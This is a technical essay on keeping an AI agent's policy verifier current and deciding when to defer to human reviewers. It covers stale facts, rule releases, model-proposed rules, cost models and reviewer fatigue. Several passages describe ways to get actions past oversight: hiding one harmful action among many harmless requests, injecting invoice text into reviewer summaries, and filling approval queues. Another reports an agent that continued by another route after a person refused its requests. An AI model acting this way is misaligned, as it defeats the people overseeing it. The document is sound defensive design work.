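A change in a tool can quickly do a lot of damage. Suppose the payment tool takes amounts in cents and, after an update, takes them in dollars. The agent, still using cents, proposes the $1,840 payment as 184,000. The rule passes it because it is under the limit of 200,000, and the tool tries to pay $184,000. Only a limit outside the verifier, such as a bank account that never holds more than $5,000, would stop the payment.

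A change of agent is harder to interpret. If a rule blocks half as many actions after the switch, the new agent may be breaking the policy less often, or in ways the rule doesn't cover. Someone has to read a sample of the allowed actions to find out which.

*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) records 118 failures by AI agents that edited one collection of documents and scripts, nearly all of them within six weeks. Outdated documentation was the largest group, with 48 failures, although 35 of these came from audits on a single day. Automatic checks stopped only the kind of staleness they were written for, and a different kind turned up within one to nine days of each new check.

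### How fast a list of facts decays

Suppose the operations agent's company has 200 supplier entries, and each has a 2% chance of changing in any month. After a year without a refresh, the expected number of wrong entries is:

200 × (1 − 0.98¹²) ≈ 43

About four entries change each month, which makes 48 changes in a year, but some entries change more than once. The number of wrong entries depends on how long ago the company refreshed the list:

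| Time since the last refresh | Wrong entries |
|---|---|
| 1 day | Fewer than 1 |
| 1 month | 4 |
| 3 months | 12 |
| 12 months | 43 |

Missing entries do damage too. Wu and Gong repeated their test of Sentinel with randomly deleted records 50 times at each of several levels:

| Entities present | Violations caught, on average | Range over 50 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 79.6% | 56.7% to 98.3% |
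| 50% | 51.6% | 28.3% to 78.3% |
| 0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |

False blocks stayed at zero. Even with no entities, Sentinel caught a fifth of the violations because some of its checks use only facts about the session, such as whether the conversation began in an internal channel.

The ranges are wide because some entities matter much more than others. Removing just the most connected outside contact lowered detection by 23.3 percentage points. For eight of the 26 entities that Wu and Gong classed as critical, removing that entity alone made no difference. A company that can't refresh everything daily should start with the suppliers and documents that the agent uses most.

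The experiment's design guarantees the 100% in the first row, and the main test showed that Sentinel catches less than that even with complete records. The experiment tested missing entries but not outdated ones, which can cause both kinds of error. On a list of approved recipients, a missing entry leads to a false block, and an entry that should have been removed leads to a missed violation.

An outdated bank account can go unnoticed for longer. If the payment tool takes the account from the supplier's record and the verifier checks it against the same record, the check always passes. The company finds out when the bank returns the money or the supplier asks for it.

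### Why complaints loosen the rules

When the verifier blocks a legitimate payment, the supplier phones and an employee complains to the builder, but a payment to a fraudster that the verifier allows looks like any other. In Wu and Gong's experiment, Sentinel's detection fell by about half without a single false block, so users would have had nothing to complain about.

Suppose a rule wrongly blocks 10 actions and misses 10 violations every month. People report eight of the wrong blocks and one of the missed violations, and the builder adjusts the rule after each report. Over a year, the builder makes 96 changes that loosen the rule and 12 that tighten it, although the two kinds of error were equally common at the start.

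To correct for this, someone has to look for missed violations among the allowed actions. If one allowed action in 1,000 breaks the policy, a random sample of 100 has about a 10% chance of containing a violation. Sampling 100 every month raises the chance to 70% over a year. Reviewers can find violations more efficiently by also checking actions that are more likely to be wrong, such as payments just below the limit, the first payment to a changed account and anything that passed only because of an exception.

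The builder can also send the verifier invented violations every week, without connecting it to the real tools. These tests show whether a rule still works at all, but they overstate how much it catches. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi had language models audit documentation that contained 47 known outdated statements and 20 planted errors. In a single audit, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found on average 80% of the planted errors but only 50% of the outdated statements. Three audits together found 64% of the outdated statements. Few of the findings were wrong, so a model can usefully compare the stored policy sentences with the current policy document, but the two may still differ when it reports nothing.

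Block rates can't replace this work. Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Guardrail*, describe a system that Uber uses to keep customer-facing agents within their intended jobs. They warn that block rates, and disagreements between an old and a new version of the guardrail, only identify cases worth investigating. Measuring an error rate requires cases with known right answers. They get these by first having a stronger model judge each conversation without seeing the guardrail's decision. The cases where the two disagree then go to independent review, along with a sample of those where they agree, because errors that both models make would otherwise be missed.

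### Keeping facts and tools current

**Owners and dates.** Each rule's record already names an owner. It also needs a review date, and every exception needs an expiry date. An exception should stop applying when it expires, but a rule must stay in force after its review date, and the verifier should alert the owner. Otherwise a forgotten review would switch off the daily cap.

**Facts.** The verifier should copy its facts from the systems where employees maintain them, such as the personnel system for staff and the finance system for suppliers. A new bank account still has to go through the checks for new recipients before it enters the finance system. The copying can fail in several ways:

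- It may add new entries without removing old ones, which leaves former employees on the list.
- It may stop working without anyone noticing, because the verifier carries on with the old copy. Each copy therefore needs a maximum age, such as 24 hours, after which the verifier defers the actions that depend on it.
- A broken export may deliver an empty list, and the verifier would then block every payment. If about four suppliers change in a normal month, a refresh that changes 30 should wait until a person has looked at it.

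**Tools.** When a builder approves a tool, the verifier stores a fingerprint of its name, description and parameters. The verifier recomputes the fingerprint whenever it connects to the tool and refuses all calls to the tool if the fingerprint has changed. The builder then reads the new description, updates the prediction and the rules, and approves the tool again. Without this check, the new "bcc" field would let the agent send documents to people the recipient rule doesn't check.

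A fingerprint can't detect a change in a tool's behavior if its description stays the same. Railway made its deletion call safer by adding a 48-hour delay, but removing such a delay would make a rule that treats the deletion as recoverable wrong. The verifier should therefore compare the actual change with the predicted one after each commit and block further use of the tool if they don't match, which limits the damage to the first wrong action.

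### Releasing a new version

Even a correction to one rule can break another, so each change needs a controlled release. Uber's process has these steps:

1. An editor copies the current policy and changes only the copy. The version in use is a fixed snapshot that later edits can't affect.
2. The team divides its examples into those that may inspire changes and those reserved for testing. Near-duplicates and variants of the same attack stay together, so that the test doesn't contain a case the editor has effectively seen.
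3. The new version has to reach set thresholds on three groups of test cases: clear cases that it must never get wrong, attacks and difficult cases, and a sample of real traffic.
4. A person who is independent of the change reviews it.
5. The new version runs on real traffic in observation mode.
6. It then makes real decisions for a limited share of the traffic. If it does worse than the old version, the team stops the release and keeps or restores the old snapshot.

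An automatic tool may suggest changes to a draft of the policy, but it can't relabel examples, approve its own suggestions or change the version in use. The team also limits how many examples may come from one source, because an attacker could otherwise shift the policy by sending many requests.

In a test with four simulated agents, Pal and colleagues revised a list of permitted requests once, after studying its errors. The share of forbidden messages that got through fell from 9.9% to 4.7%, while wrongful blocks stayed at about 3.7%. They tested the revised list on the same benchmark whose errors guided the revision, so results on new messages may be worse. Uber reports wrongful blocks below 1% and wrongful approvals below 2% in production.

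Persona Guardrail is a language model that classifies messages to and from the agent and doesn't check tool calls, but its release process also suits a verifier, with some adjustments for money. If the old and new versions each handle some payments, both must reserve from the same ledger, or the agent could spend $5,000 under each. Urgent restrictions also shouldn't wait for observation mode. If finance learns that a fraudster controls a supplier's account, the verifier should block that account immediately, while a change that permits more can go through all the steps.

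The company should be able to roll back its rules without also rolling back the data they use. If a rollback restored last month's supplier list, it would readmit the fraudster's account. It must also leave the payment ledger unchanged, because the day's payments still count towards the cap.

The fixed test set of clear cases for the operations agent can include the paired cases from the original tests and every error confirmed since then. When a new version fails one of these cases, the builder shouldn't change the expected answer to make the test pass. Only the rule's owner may change it, and only because the policy has changed.

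### Counting changed decisions

A fixed test set covers only cases with agreed answers. The builder can also run the old and new versions on a large number of past actions and look at every decision that differs. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, define a statistic for this. If g_t(x) is the outcome that version t chooses for request x, then:

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

D is the probability that the two versions choose different outcomes for the same request. For a verifier, the outcomes are allow, block and defer. Suppose the builder changes how the verifier converts currencies and replays 3,000 past actions, giving both versions the same facts:

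| Old decision | New decision | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Allow | 12 |
| Allow | Block | 9 |
| Allow | Defer | 3 |
| Any | Same as before | 2,976 |

Here D is 24/3,000, or 0.8%. The number of blocks fell by only three, so a comparison of block rates would have hidden most of the changes. A person can read all 24 actions in an afternoon, and should begin with the 12 that the new version would allow, because people are unlikely to report actions that were wrongly allowed.

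Decisions may change because the update corrected errors, and D can be 0 when both versions make the same mistake. D also weights all actions equally, so a $20 payment counts as much as the deletion of a database. Abbas and colleagues propose D for finding silent changes and recommend scoring correctness separately. Their paper is conceptual and contains no measurements of how well this works.

### Letting a model propose the changes

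Keeping rules current takes a lot of work, and several research systems try to automate it. *SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed safeguards with safeguards that the system updated after every task, over a sequence of 1,024 tasks. The safeguards included prompts, stored lessons and permission policies. Unsafe outcomes fell from 28.4% with fixed safeguards to 18.0% with updated ones, and task success rose from 43.8% to 75.2%.

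These are large gains, but the system received feedback after each benchmark task on whether the outcome had been safe. A company rarely gets such complete feedback. Cheng and colleagues also note that accumulated safety knowledge can become redundant, contradictory and harder to maintain.

*VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, October 2026) addresses the contradictions. In its system, a language model may propose changes to the rules, but a program decides which changes to accept and which rules to enforce. Learning rules from records predates AI agents. Researchers were deriving access rules from system logs in 2014, and by 2018 they were working on the problem that sparse logs can produce rules that permit too much.

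VEPA works as follows:

1. **Describe the action.** A language model turns each action into a record with eight fields, including the actor, the data, the recipient and the authorization. The values come from a fixed vocabulary, and the model writes "unknown" when it can't determine one.
2. **Apply the rules.** Each rule has a list of conditions and a decision. For example, if the data is confidential and the recipient is external, refuse. If no rule applies, VEPA makes no decision and can pass the action to a judging model.
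3. **Collect feedback.** After each round, the system learns the right answer for some of the actions. It separates the cases that the rules got right from those that they got wrong or didn't cover.
4. **Propose edits.** A language model suggests adding, deleting, rewriting, splitting or merging rules. It makes up to 30 proposals per round.
5. **Reject conflicts.** A program checks that each rule is valid and that no action could match two rules with opposite decisions. It tests every combination of values that the vocabulary allows, not just past cases. If it finds a conflict, it sends the two rules back to the model.
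6. **Choose a version.** The program scores the remaining versions on how many failures they repair and how well they preserve earlier correct decisions. It picks the version whose lower score is highest, so a version can't win by repairing many failures while breaking much that worked.
7. **Wait for evidence.** A new rule has no effect until enough labelled cases support it. If later cases contradict an active rule, it can lose its authority again.

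Missing facts need care in step 2 because they can satisfy a negative condition. For example, "the recipient is not external" is true of a recipient marked "unknown" unless the rule explicitly excludes that value.

**How much evidence a rule needs.** Let *s* be the number of labelled cases that agree with a rule and *c* the number that contradict it. VEPA starts by treating every error rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After the cases come in, its estimate of the rule's error rate follows this distribution:

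Beta(1 + c, 1 + s)

The rule becomes active when the median of this distribution is 5% or lower. That takes 13 supporting cases if none contradict the rule, about 32 if one does, and about 51 if two do.

The median is a lenient standard, because it allows up to a 50% chance that the true error rate is above 5%. Being 95% certain that the rate is below 5% would require 58 supporting cases with no contradictions. The estimate is also somewhat optimistic, because the model may have written the rule to fit the same cases now used as evidence for it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest counting only cases that arrive after the rule was written, but rules would then take longer to become active.

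A 5% error rate also matters more for rules that allow actions than for rules that refuse them. At that rate, one in 20 of the payments a rule allows breaks the policy, whereas a mistaken refusal blocks an action the policy permits. VEPA can set a stricter standard for rules that allow actions, but the experiments used the same standard for both.

The researchers tested VEPA on 3,293 recorded cases from three benchmarks. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that drops as false blocks or missed violations increase, and averaged it over the allow and refuse decisions. By the last round, VEPA scored 0.81 on ASSEBench-Safety, 0.02 above the best alternative, and 0.76 on ATBench, 0.09 above the best alternative. On a mixture of all three benchmarks, it scored 0.86 and the best alternative scored 0.80.

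These scores cover only the cases that VEPA's active rules decided. The other methods were given the same cases, but VEPA could skip any its rules didn't yet cover. By the end, its rules decided between 80% and 89% of new cases. In a further test, a judging model decided the rest, and the combined system still did better than the alternatives on the full set.

The program's checks contributed the most to the score. Removing them lowered it by 0.13 over the whole mixture, compared with 0.03 for removing the evidence requirement. VEPA's updates also did less harm than those of other systems. Of the cases that every method originally got right, VEPA later got 3.8% wrong, compared with 8.5% for LiSA, a system that stores its lessons as text. Even 3.8% would be a lot for a payment system, at 114 new errors per 3,000 previously correct decisions.

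With 10% of the feedback labels reversed at random, VEPA scored 0.81, and two systems that store lessons as text scored 0.77 and 0.76. When the wrong labels were only on cases where an attacker had planted instructions for the agent, VEPA scored 0.83 and the best alternative scored 0.81.

Neither test reflects the situation of a company that learns about errors mainly from complaints. In the experiments, the system received labels for a random half of the cases. Complaints about false blocks would supply only the label "this should have been allowed", so they would count only against rules that refuse actions. A refusal rule with 13 supporting cases would lose its authority after a single complaint, because it would then need about 32, so anyone could disable it by filing one convincing complaint.

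The operations agent's three limits apply because the company has decided on them, so they should not depend on evidence of this kind. VEPA also couldn't express the daily cap, since its rules compare categories and can't add up payments. A similar system could still help draft detailed rules about recipients, provided the owner approves them instead of the system activating them automatically.

### Retiring rules

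People add a rule after something goes wrong, but rarely have a reason to remove it. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's instructions for agents grew from 4,921 to 15,122 words in 41 days, despite a manual clean-up halfway through that cut them by 32%. A size limit on the main file didn't stop the growth, because new rules went into other files. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's study also cites Chakrabarti's finding that instruction files in 1,867 software projects grew by 226% on average over their lifetimes, and that people were less likely to delete older instructions.

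Extra rules can block legitimate actions. When Pal and colleagues added a list of forbidden requests to their revised list of permitted ones, the share of forbidden messages that got through fell from 4.7% to 2.0%, but wrongful blocks rose from 3.6% to 8.2% and overall accuracy fell slightly. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's project, a check for dangerous commands blocked a harmless edit that only quoted one. It also missed a real form of the command because an extra option came before the word the check searched for.

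To find out whether old fixes were still necessary, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recreated five past failures with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each ran three times without the fix and three times with it:

| Past failure | Fix | Failures without the fix | Failures with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving outdated counts in the documentation | Automatic check | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Quoting a decision that a later one had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
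| Using forbidden punctuation in a letter | Automatic check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Running a reset that erases unsaved work | Block on the command | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Greatly overestimating how long a task takes | Written rule | Agent declined the task | Agent declined the task |

The agent finished four of the tasks, and in three of them the old failure didn't return even without its fix. This suggests that some rules remain in place after the problems that led to them are gone. All 30 runs took ten minutes and cost about $3.55, so the test is cheap enough to repeat after every change of model.

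The evidence is thin, though. With no failures in three runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 63% (at 95% confidence). The punctuation test removed the automatic check but left a written ban in place, and in the reset test the agent never tried the dangerous command. Only the reversed-decision test both removed a written rule and put the agent in the situation the rule was meant for. The original failures also happened with other models, so the newer model may not explain the difference. All the data come from a project that one person designed, maintained and studied.

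The agent declined the last task because the copied files contained old deadlines while the computer's clock showed the current date. The deadlines looked urgent, and another rule required the agent to put them first. A company that replays old situations should therefore restore the facts and set the clock back.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends recording which model made each rule necessary and setting a date to retest the rule. This makes sense for instructions in a prompt, which take up space and may distract the agent. But a newer model passing the retest is a poor reason to remove a coded limit on payments, such as a daily cap. The cap takes almost no computation to check, and it still protects the company if a later model, a software fault or an attacker causes a burst of payments.

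A rule that has blocked nothing for a year may be unnecessary, but it may also be broken, or another rule may catch the same actions first. Testing the rule with an invented violation can show which is true. Better reasons to retire a rule are that the company has withdrawn the policy sentence behind it, the tool it checks no longer exists, or automated analysis proves that another rule covers every case. If the reason is less certain, the builder can move the rule back to observation mode for a few months and restore it if it flags an action it should have blocked.

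## When the verifier should ask a human

The verifier defers to a person when its rules and facts aren't enough to decide whether to allow an action. Reviews take time and reviewers make mistakes, so the verifier should first try quicker ways to decide.

### Five grounds for deferring

| Ground | Example | What might settle it without a person |
|---|---|---|
| A fact is missing | The agent wants to send a draft lease to an outside surveyor, but the lease has no label | A lookup in the document system |
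| A term needs judgement | A user tells the agent to send an auditor "the relevant contracts" | A smaller action: send only the contracts named in the audit letter |
| Two rules conflict | An erasure order covers a customer's file, but a legal hold forbids deleting part of it | A smaller action: delete only the part outside the hold |
| The action is allowed but large or irreversible | The agent wants to permanently delete 900 old test records | A reversible version: archive them |
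| Nothing like it has come up before | The agent wants to pay a supplier in a new country | A smaller action: send $1 and ask the supplier to confirm it |

When the verifier is missing a fact, it can often look it up. If the ledger is down, the verifier should wait and try again, because a human reviewer would have to consult the same ledger. A person can help when nobody has recorded the fact, such as whether the goods arrived undamaged.

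Interpreting an undefined term such as "the relevant contracts" takes judgement, and a lookup rarely helps. The person who wrote the term can explain what they meant, and is often the right person to ask.

**Conflicts.** When rules conflict, the verifier can always reach a decision if a block overrides an allow, but blocking can itself break an obligation, such as a legal deadline for erasing data. The company can decide in advance which rule takes priority. Records can conflict too. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared memory for agents that settles most contradictions by rule. It keeps a newer record over an outdated one that arrives late, and otherwise favors the source with more authority. It sets the new entry aside for a person only when two sources with equal authority disagree.

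**Large or irreversible actions.** A payment can't be made reversible, but the tool can schedule it for the next morning so that finance has time to cancel it. Splitting an action into smaller ones reduces the loss each part can cause, but all the parts must count towards the same limits.

The verifier can detect simple kinds of novelty by counting earlier actions with the same tool, supplier and currency. For tools the builder has approved, a small trial or a run in a copy of the system can then show what the action does.

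### Looking up a fact before asking

How much checking a fact needs depends on the action. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that stored a shipping address sixty days ago. The agent can use the address for printed documents without checking, because a mistake would be less trouble than the check. Before shipping something valuable, it should confirm the address, even though the address is no less reliable than it was for the documents. If it can't confirm the address, it should decline to ship.

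A check is worth doing only if its result could change the decision. If a payment would break the daily cap, the verifier will block it whether or not the goods arrived, so checking for delivery is unnecessary.

Wang and colleagues built this idea into AMV-Guard. It lists the facts an action depends on, estimates how likely each is to be wrong, and estimates the loss if the agent acts on a wrong one. It then runs the check with the largest expected saving, updates its estimates and repeats. When no remaining check is worth running, it lets the action proceed or declines it.

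Sometimes two checks could change the decision together, but neither could alone. For example, a payment may be safe only if both the supplier is active and the goods have arrived. AMV-Guard therefore looks two checks ahead when no single check seems worthwhile. In a development test, this raised the share of safe actions it let through from 17% to 100%.

On ToolSandbox, a benchmark of simulated tool use, letting every action through led to harm in two-thirds of cases. AMV-Guard and a simpler version that didn't adapt its checks both reduced this to zero, but AMV-Guard spent a third less on checking. The two-thirds and zero figures exclude harm from mistakes in the agent's own plan. When that harm is included, 7% of AMV-Guard's runs ended in harm.

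The results were weaker in AppWorld, a second simulated environment, where the researchers used only the part that chooses when to check. Checking costs fell by 21% compared with the simpler version, but 7.9% of cases still led to harm and the agent completed slightly fewer tasks.

Another test varied only the size of the possible loss. The system ran checks in none of the low-loss cases, 16% of the medium ones and 63% of the high ones. Someone has to supply the loss figures, and the system can't check a fact it failed to list. Unlisted facts are a smaller problem for coded rules, because each rule already names the facts it uses.

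### The cost of allowing, blocking and reviewing

The classical rule for when to decline a decision comes from Chow (1970). Suppose a program sorts items into classes, with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and *d* for declining to answer. The program should decline whenever its chance of being wrong is greater than *d*. If *d* is 0.1, it answers when that chance is 7% and declines when the chance is 15%.

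A verifier needs a more detailed version, because its two kinds of error have different costs and the person who reviews the action can also be wrong. Let:

- *p* be the chance that the action breaks the policy
- *L* be the loss if it does and goes ahead
- *B* be the loss from blocking a legitimate action
- *c* be the price of a review
- *m* be the share of violations that the reviewer wrongly approves
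- *f* be the share of legitimate actions that the reviewer wrongly refuses

The expected costs are:

Allow: pL

Block: (1 − p)B

Review: c + p·m·L + (1 − p)·f·B

The last line adds the price of the review, the expected loss from violations the reviewer approves, and the expected loss from legitimate actions the reviewer refuses.

Suppose a lookup finds no label for the draft lease. The company estimates a 2% chance that the surveyor may not see it. A leak would weaken the company's position in a negotiation and cost $50,000, while a wrong block would cost $200 in delays. A review costs $15, and the reviewer wrongly approves 10% of violations and wrongly refuses 5% of legitimate actions. Review is then the cheapest answer:

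- Allow: 0.02 × $50,000 = $1,000
- Block: 0.98 × $200 = $196
- Review: $15 + 0.02 × 0.10 × $50,000 + 0.98 × 0.05 × $200 ≈ $125

Changing one number can change the answer:

| Chance of a violation | Violations the reviewer approves | Allow | Block | Review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | $1,000 | $196 | $125 | Review |
| 2% | 90% | $1,000 | $196 | $925 | Block |
| 0.01% | 10% | $5 | $200 | $25 | Allow |

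With the careful reviewer, review is cheapest when the chance of a violation is between about 0.06% and 3.4%, so a rough estimate of that chance is often enough. For example, if the company knows only that the chance is between 1% and 3%, it should still choose review. The reviewer's accuracy matters more here than the exact chance. At a 2% chance, review is cheaper than blocking only if the reviewer catches at least 83% of violations.

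The best choice also depends on the size of the possible loss. At a 2% chance and with the careful reviewer, the verifier should allow actions that could lose less than about $1,400, defer those that could lose up to about $86,000, and block those that could lose more. Blocking is better for the largest losses because the reviewer still approves one violation in ten. Wang and colleagues prove that automatic checks follow the same pattern. As the possible loss grows, the best choice can move from proceeding to checking, and then to declining without a check if the check can be wrong.

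### How well people review requests

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts, up from 93% in an earlier Anthropic article. This rate doesn't measure how often users make mistakes, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if only 1% were harmful.

A better measure is how often the reviewer refuses dangerous requests planted as a test. In Anthropic's trial, paid testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If a reviewer missed 86% of violations, as the testers did overall, reviewing the lease would cost about $889, more than four times as much as blocking it. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than an employee handling company money.

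Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the sessions that a model reviewed. These figures depend on a model's grading of the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of work they did in each.

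Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without software backgrounds. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The study compared three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Average number of requests | Extra actions approved when asked |
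|---|---|---|
| The person decides on every action | 18 | 40% |
| A model allows some actions and refers the rest | 10 | 46% |
| The person sets rules in advance and decides on the rest | 10.9 | 67% |

People who answered all 18 requests approved the smallest share of extra actions, so reducing the number of requests doesn't by itself make people more careful. The comparison with the third group is imperfect because its members saw only the actions that their own rules sent to them for review, and the study later recruited more people for that group alone. Some of the extra actions were also fairly harmless, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 84% to 100% of people in each group approved. Participants felt about equally in control under all three arrangements, so reviewers' sense of control is a poor guide to how much they catch.

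For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers consider an underestimate because people were reporting on their own behavior. But 77% paid more attention to requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. One interviewee, three hours from a deadline, described reading nothing and shipping the code once it worked.

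In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) connect these problems to older research on automation. People with *automation bias* accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. *Anchoring* makes people more likely to agree with a suggestion if they see it before forming their own view. The paper also revives Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. A reviewer who no longer handles invoices may find it harder to recognise a strange one.

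A company can reduce anchoring by having reviewers record their own answer before they see the agent's recommendation. Regularly doing the underlying work without the agent helps reviewers keep their skills.

**Volume.** Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates what happens when a tired reviewer gets more requests. In the simulation, a reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of requests. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points per request, down to a minimum of 20%. Turan applied this to 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many of them deliberately difficult:

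| Requests before the reviewer tires | Best share of actions to refer | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

No human reviewers took part, and the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. It still shows how a company could refer too many actions to reviewers. An attacker could exploit fatigue by hiding one harmful action among many harmless ones. With 50 harmless actions and a reviewer who tires after 25 requests, the attack succeeded 40% of the time when the guard referred 88% of the harmless actions. It never succeeded when the guard referred 26%.

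The $15 price of a review therefore leaves out the cost of the violations a reviewer misses in other requests because of the added work. Suppose a reviewer handles 20 requests a day like the one for the lease, and 30 low-risk requests are added. If the extra work raises the share of violations the reviewer approves from 10% to 20%, the expected cost of each of the original 20 requests rises by $100. That is $2,000 a day, or about $67 for each low-risk request.

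*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft took a similar view, telling a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to people. A builder can also limit how many requests each agent may have waiting. Once the queue is full, the verifier should block further requests, because allowing them would reward an attacker for filling the queue.

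None of the groups in these studies came close to catching the 83% of violations needed in the lease example. Most participants were ordinary users interrupted during a task, and a finance employee whose job is to check payments may do much better. The company can measure how well its reviewers do by occasionally planting an invented violation among the requests, as the builder does when testing the verifier. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such tests, and also suggest watching whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same. They warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may start trying to score well on the measure.

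### When the reviewer lacks the facts too

If the verifier defers because a fact is missing, the reviewer may not know it either. Wu and Gong point out that users often don't know, or have forgotten, which documents are restricted. In their onboarding-folder example, the user didn't know about the headcount plan and would probably confirm that the new engineer should get all three files.

The cost formula shows how serious this is. Suppose a reviewer can't tell violations from legitimate actions and approves 95% of both. Then *m* is 95% and *f* is 5%, and reviewing the lease costs about $975. In general, if such a reviewer approves a share *a* of all requests, the expected cost is:

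c + a·pL + (1 − a)·(1 − p)B

The cost of asking an uninformed reviewer is the cost of the review plus a weighted average of the costs of allowing and blocking. This total always exceeds the smaller of those two costs, so asking is never worthwhile.

One reply to this objection is that a reviewer can find facts that aren't in any record the verifier reads, for example by phoning the supplier or walking to the warehouse. This takes longer than clicking a button, so the company has to allow time for it and include that time in the cost of the review.

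The verifier can also ask someone other than the user. For example, the personnel department knows who may read the headcount plan, and the person negotiating the lease knows what the surveyor may see. Wu and Gong note that the necessary facts often exist but are spread across document records, staff directories, permission systems and earlier sessions. The verifier can collect the facts it finds there and tell the reviewer what is still missing.

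These replies don't help if nobody can get the fact in time. The verifier should then choose whichever of allowing or blocking would do less harm, which for the lease means blocking.

### What a request should contain

Many approval prompts show a command without its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80, people had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt gave too little information. In one case, an agent asked for permission to run a setup script. The request looked routine, but approving it allowed any code in the script to run.

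A request should therefore show the state delta, in words the reviewer can understand. For the lease, it could look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| What would change | Dana Ruiz, an outside surveyor, could read "Draft lease, version 4". Six employees can read it now. |
| Rule that fired | "Each document may go only to recipients permitted to have it." |
| Missing fact | The lease has no label, and its folder has none either. |
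| Can anyone undo it? | No, because she could keep a copy. |
| Reviewer | The property manager, who is negotiating the lease |
| Choices | Approve this email once, refuse this email, or refuse to let Ruiz have the lease by any route |
| Expiry | 5 p.m. today. No answer counts as refusal. |

The verifier should write its request to the human from its own records. If the agent writes it, text from a malicious invoice could end up in the summary the human reads. The *Singapore Consensus* cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to show reviewers harmless-looking summaries.

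**Reversibility.** Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners consider whether an action can be undone as well as what kind of action it is. They suggest that the prompt shown to the human should name the recovery method, or carry a stronger warning if there is none.

**An approval should cover one exact delta.** Approval for version 4 of the lease shouldn't extend to version 5 or to a second recipient. The verifier can store a fingerprint of the delta with the approval, predict the delta again just before the commit, and block the commit if the two differ. In most of the missed violations that Anthropic examined, its judging model identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't permit the agent to overwrite the project's history.

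The facts can change while a request waits for approval, so each request needs a time limit. If nobody answers in time, the verifier must block the action. Otherwise, an attacker could get an action through by waiting until the reviewer is on holiday. If blocking the action could also do harm, as with a bill due that day, the verifier should alert a backup reviewer before the request expires. It should also tell the agent whether a person refused or nobody answered, because the agent should ask again only if nobody answered.

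**The scope of a refusal.** One practitioner in Salerno and colleagues' study refused several requests from an agent. The agent then stopped asking and continued another way, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest separate options for refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. If the property manager chooses the last option in the example, the verifier can block every action that would give Ruiz the lease, including adding her to a shared folder.

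The reviewer may also want to change the request. The *Singapore Consensus* describes two kinds of human check in Amazon's Bedrock Agents. One asks the person to confirm an action, and the other hands over control so the person can change the details or add information. The verifier has to treat a changed action as a new one and run every rule on it again.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest showing a complete piece of work as one set of changes. Anthropic's figures give this some support, since users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3% of its individual permission requests. Users may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they do seem to engage with them. A batch must still list each change, or a user could unknowingly approve a change to one restricted file along with forty harmless ones.

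The reviewer needs the facts to judge the risk and the authority to accept it. Mitchell and colleagues add that reviewers shouldn't benefit from the actions they approve. For example, an employee who ordered goods for a late project has a reason to approve the payment quickly.

For the most costly actions, the company can require two approvals. If two reviewers each approve 10% of violations and their mistakes are independent, both approve only 1%. For the lease, this reduces the expected cost from $125 to about $59, including two reviews at $15 each and the cost of more wrongful refusals. The reviewers' mistakes are less likely to be independent if they read the same misleading summary or if one sees the other's answer first.

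### Turning decisions into rules

If reviewers keep getting the same question, the company should find out what would let the verifier decide without asking. Often the verifier only lacks a fact, and no new rule is needed. Suppose the verifier has deferred 40 emails because site plans have no label, and reviewers approved all 40. If the company labels the folder of site plans, the verifier can decide future cases under the existing rule.

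A new rule makes sense when reviewers keep giving the same answer for the same reason and a program can check that reason, so reviewers should record which fact decided each case. The new rule needs the same testing and owner approval as any other, even if a model proposed it and reviewers have given the same answer many times.

Someone has to be responsible for this step, because people tend to put off general decisions. In Yan's study, the participants who could set rules in advance chose "ask" 114 times out of 140. They then approved two-thirds of the extra actions they were asked about. Of the 148 extra actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 individually and rules had allowed 15.

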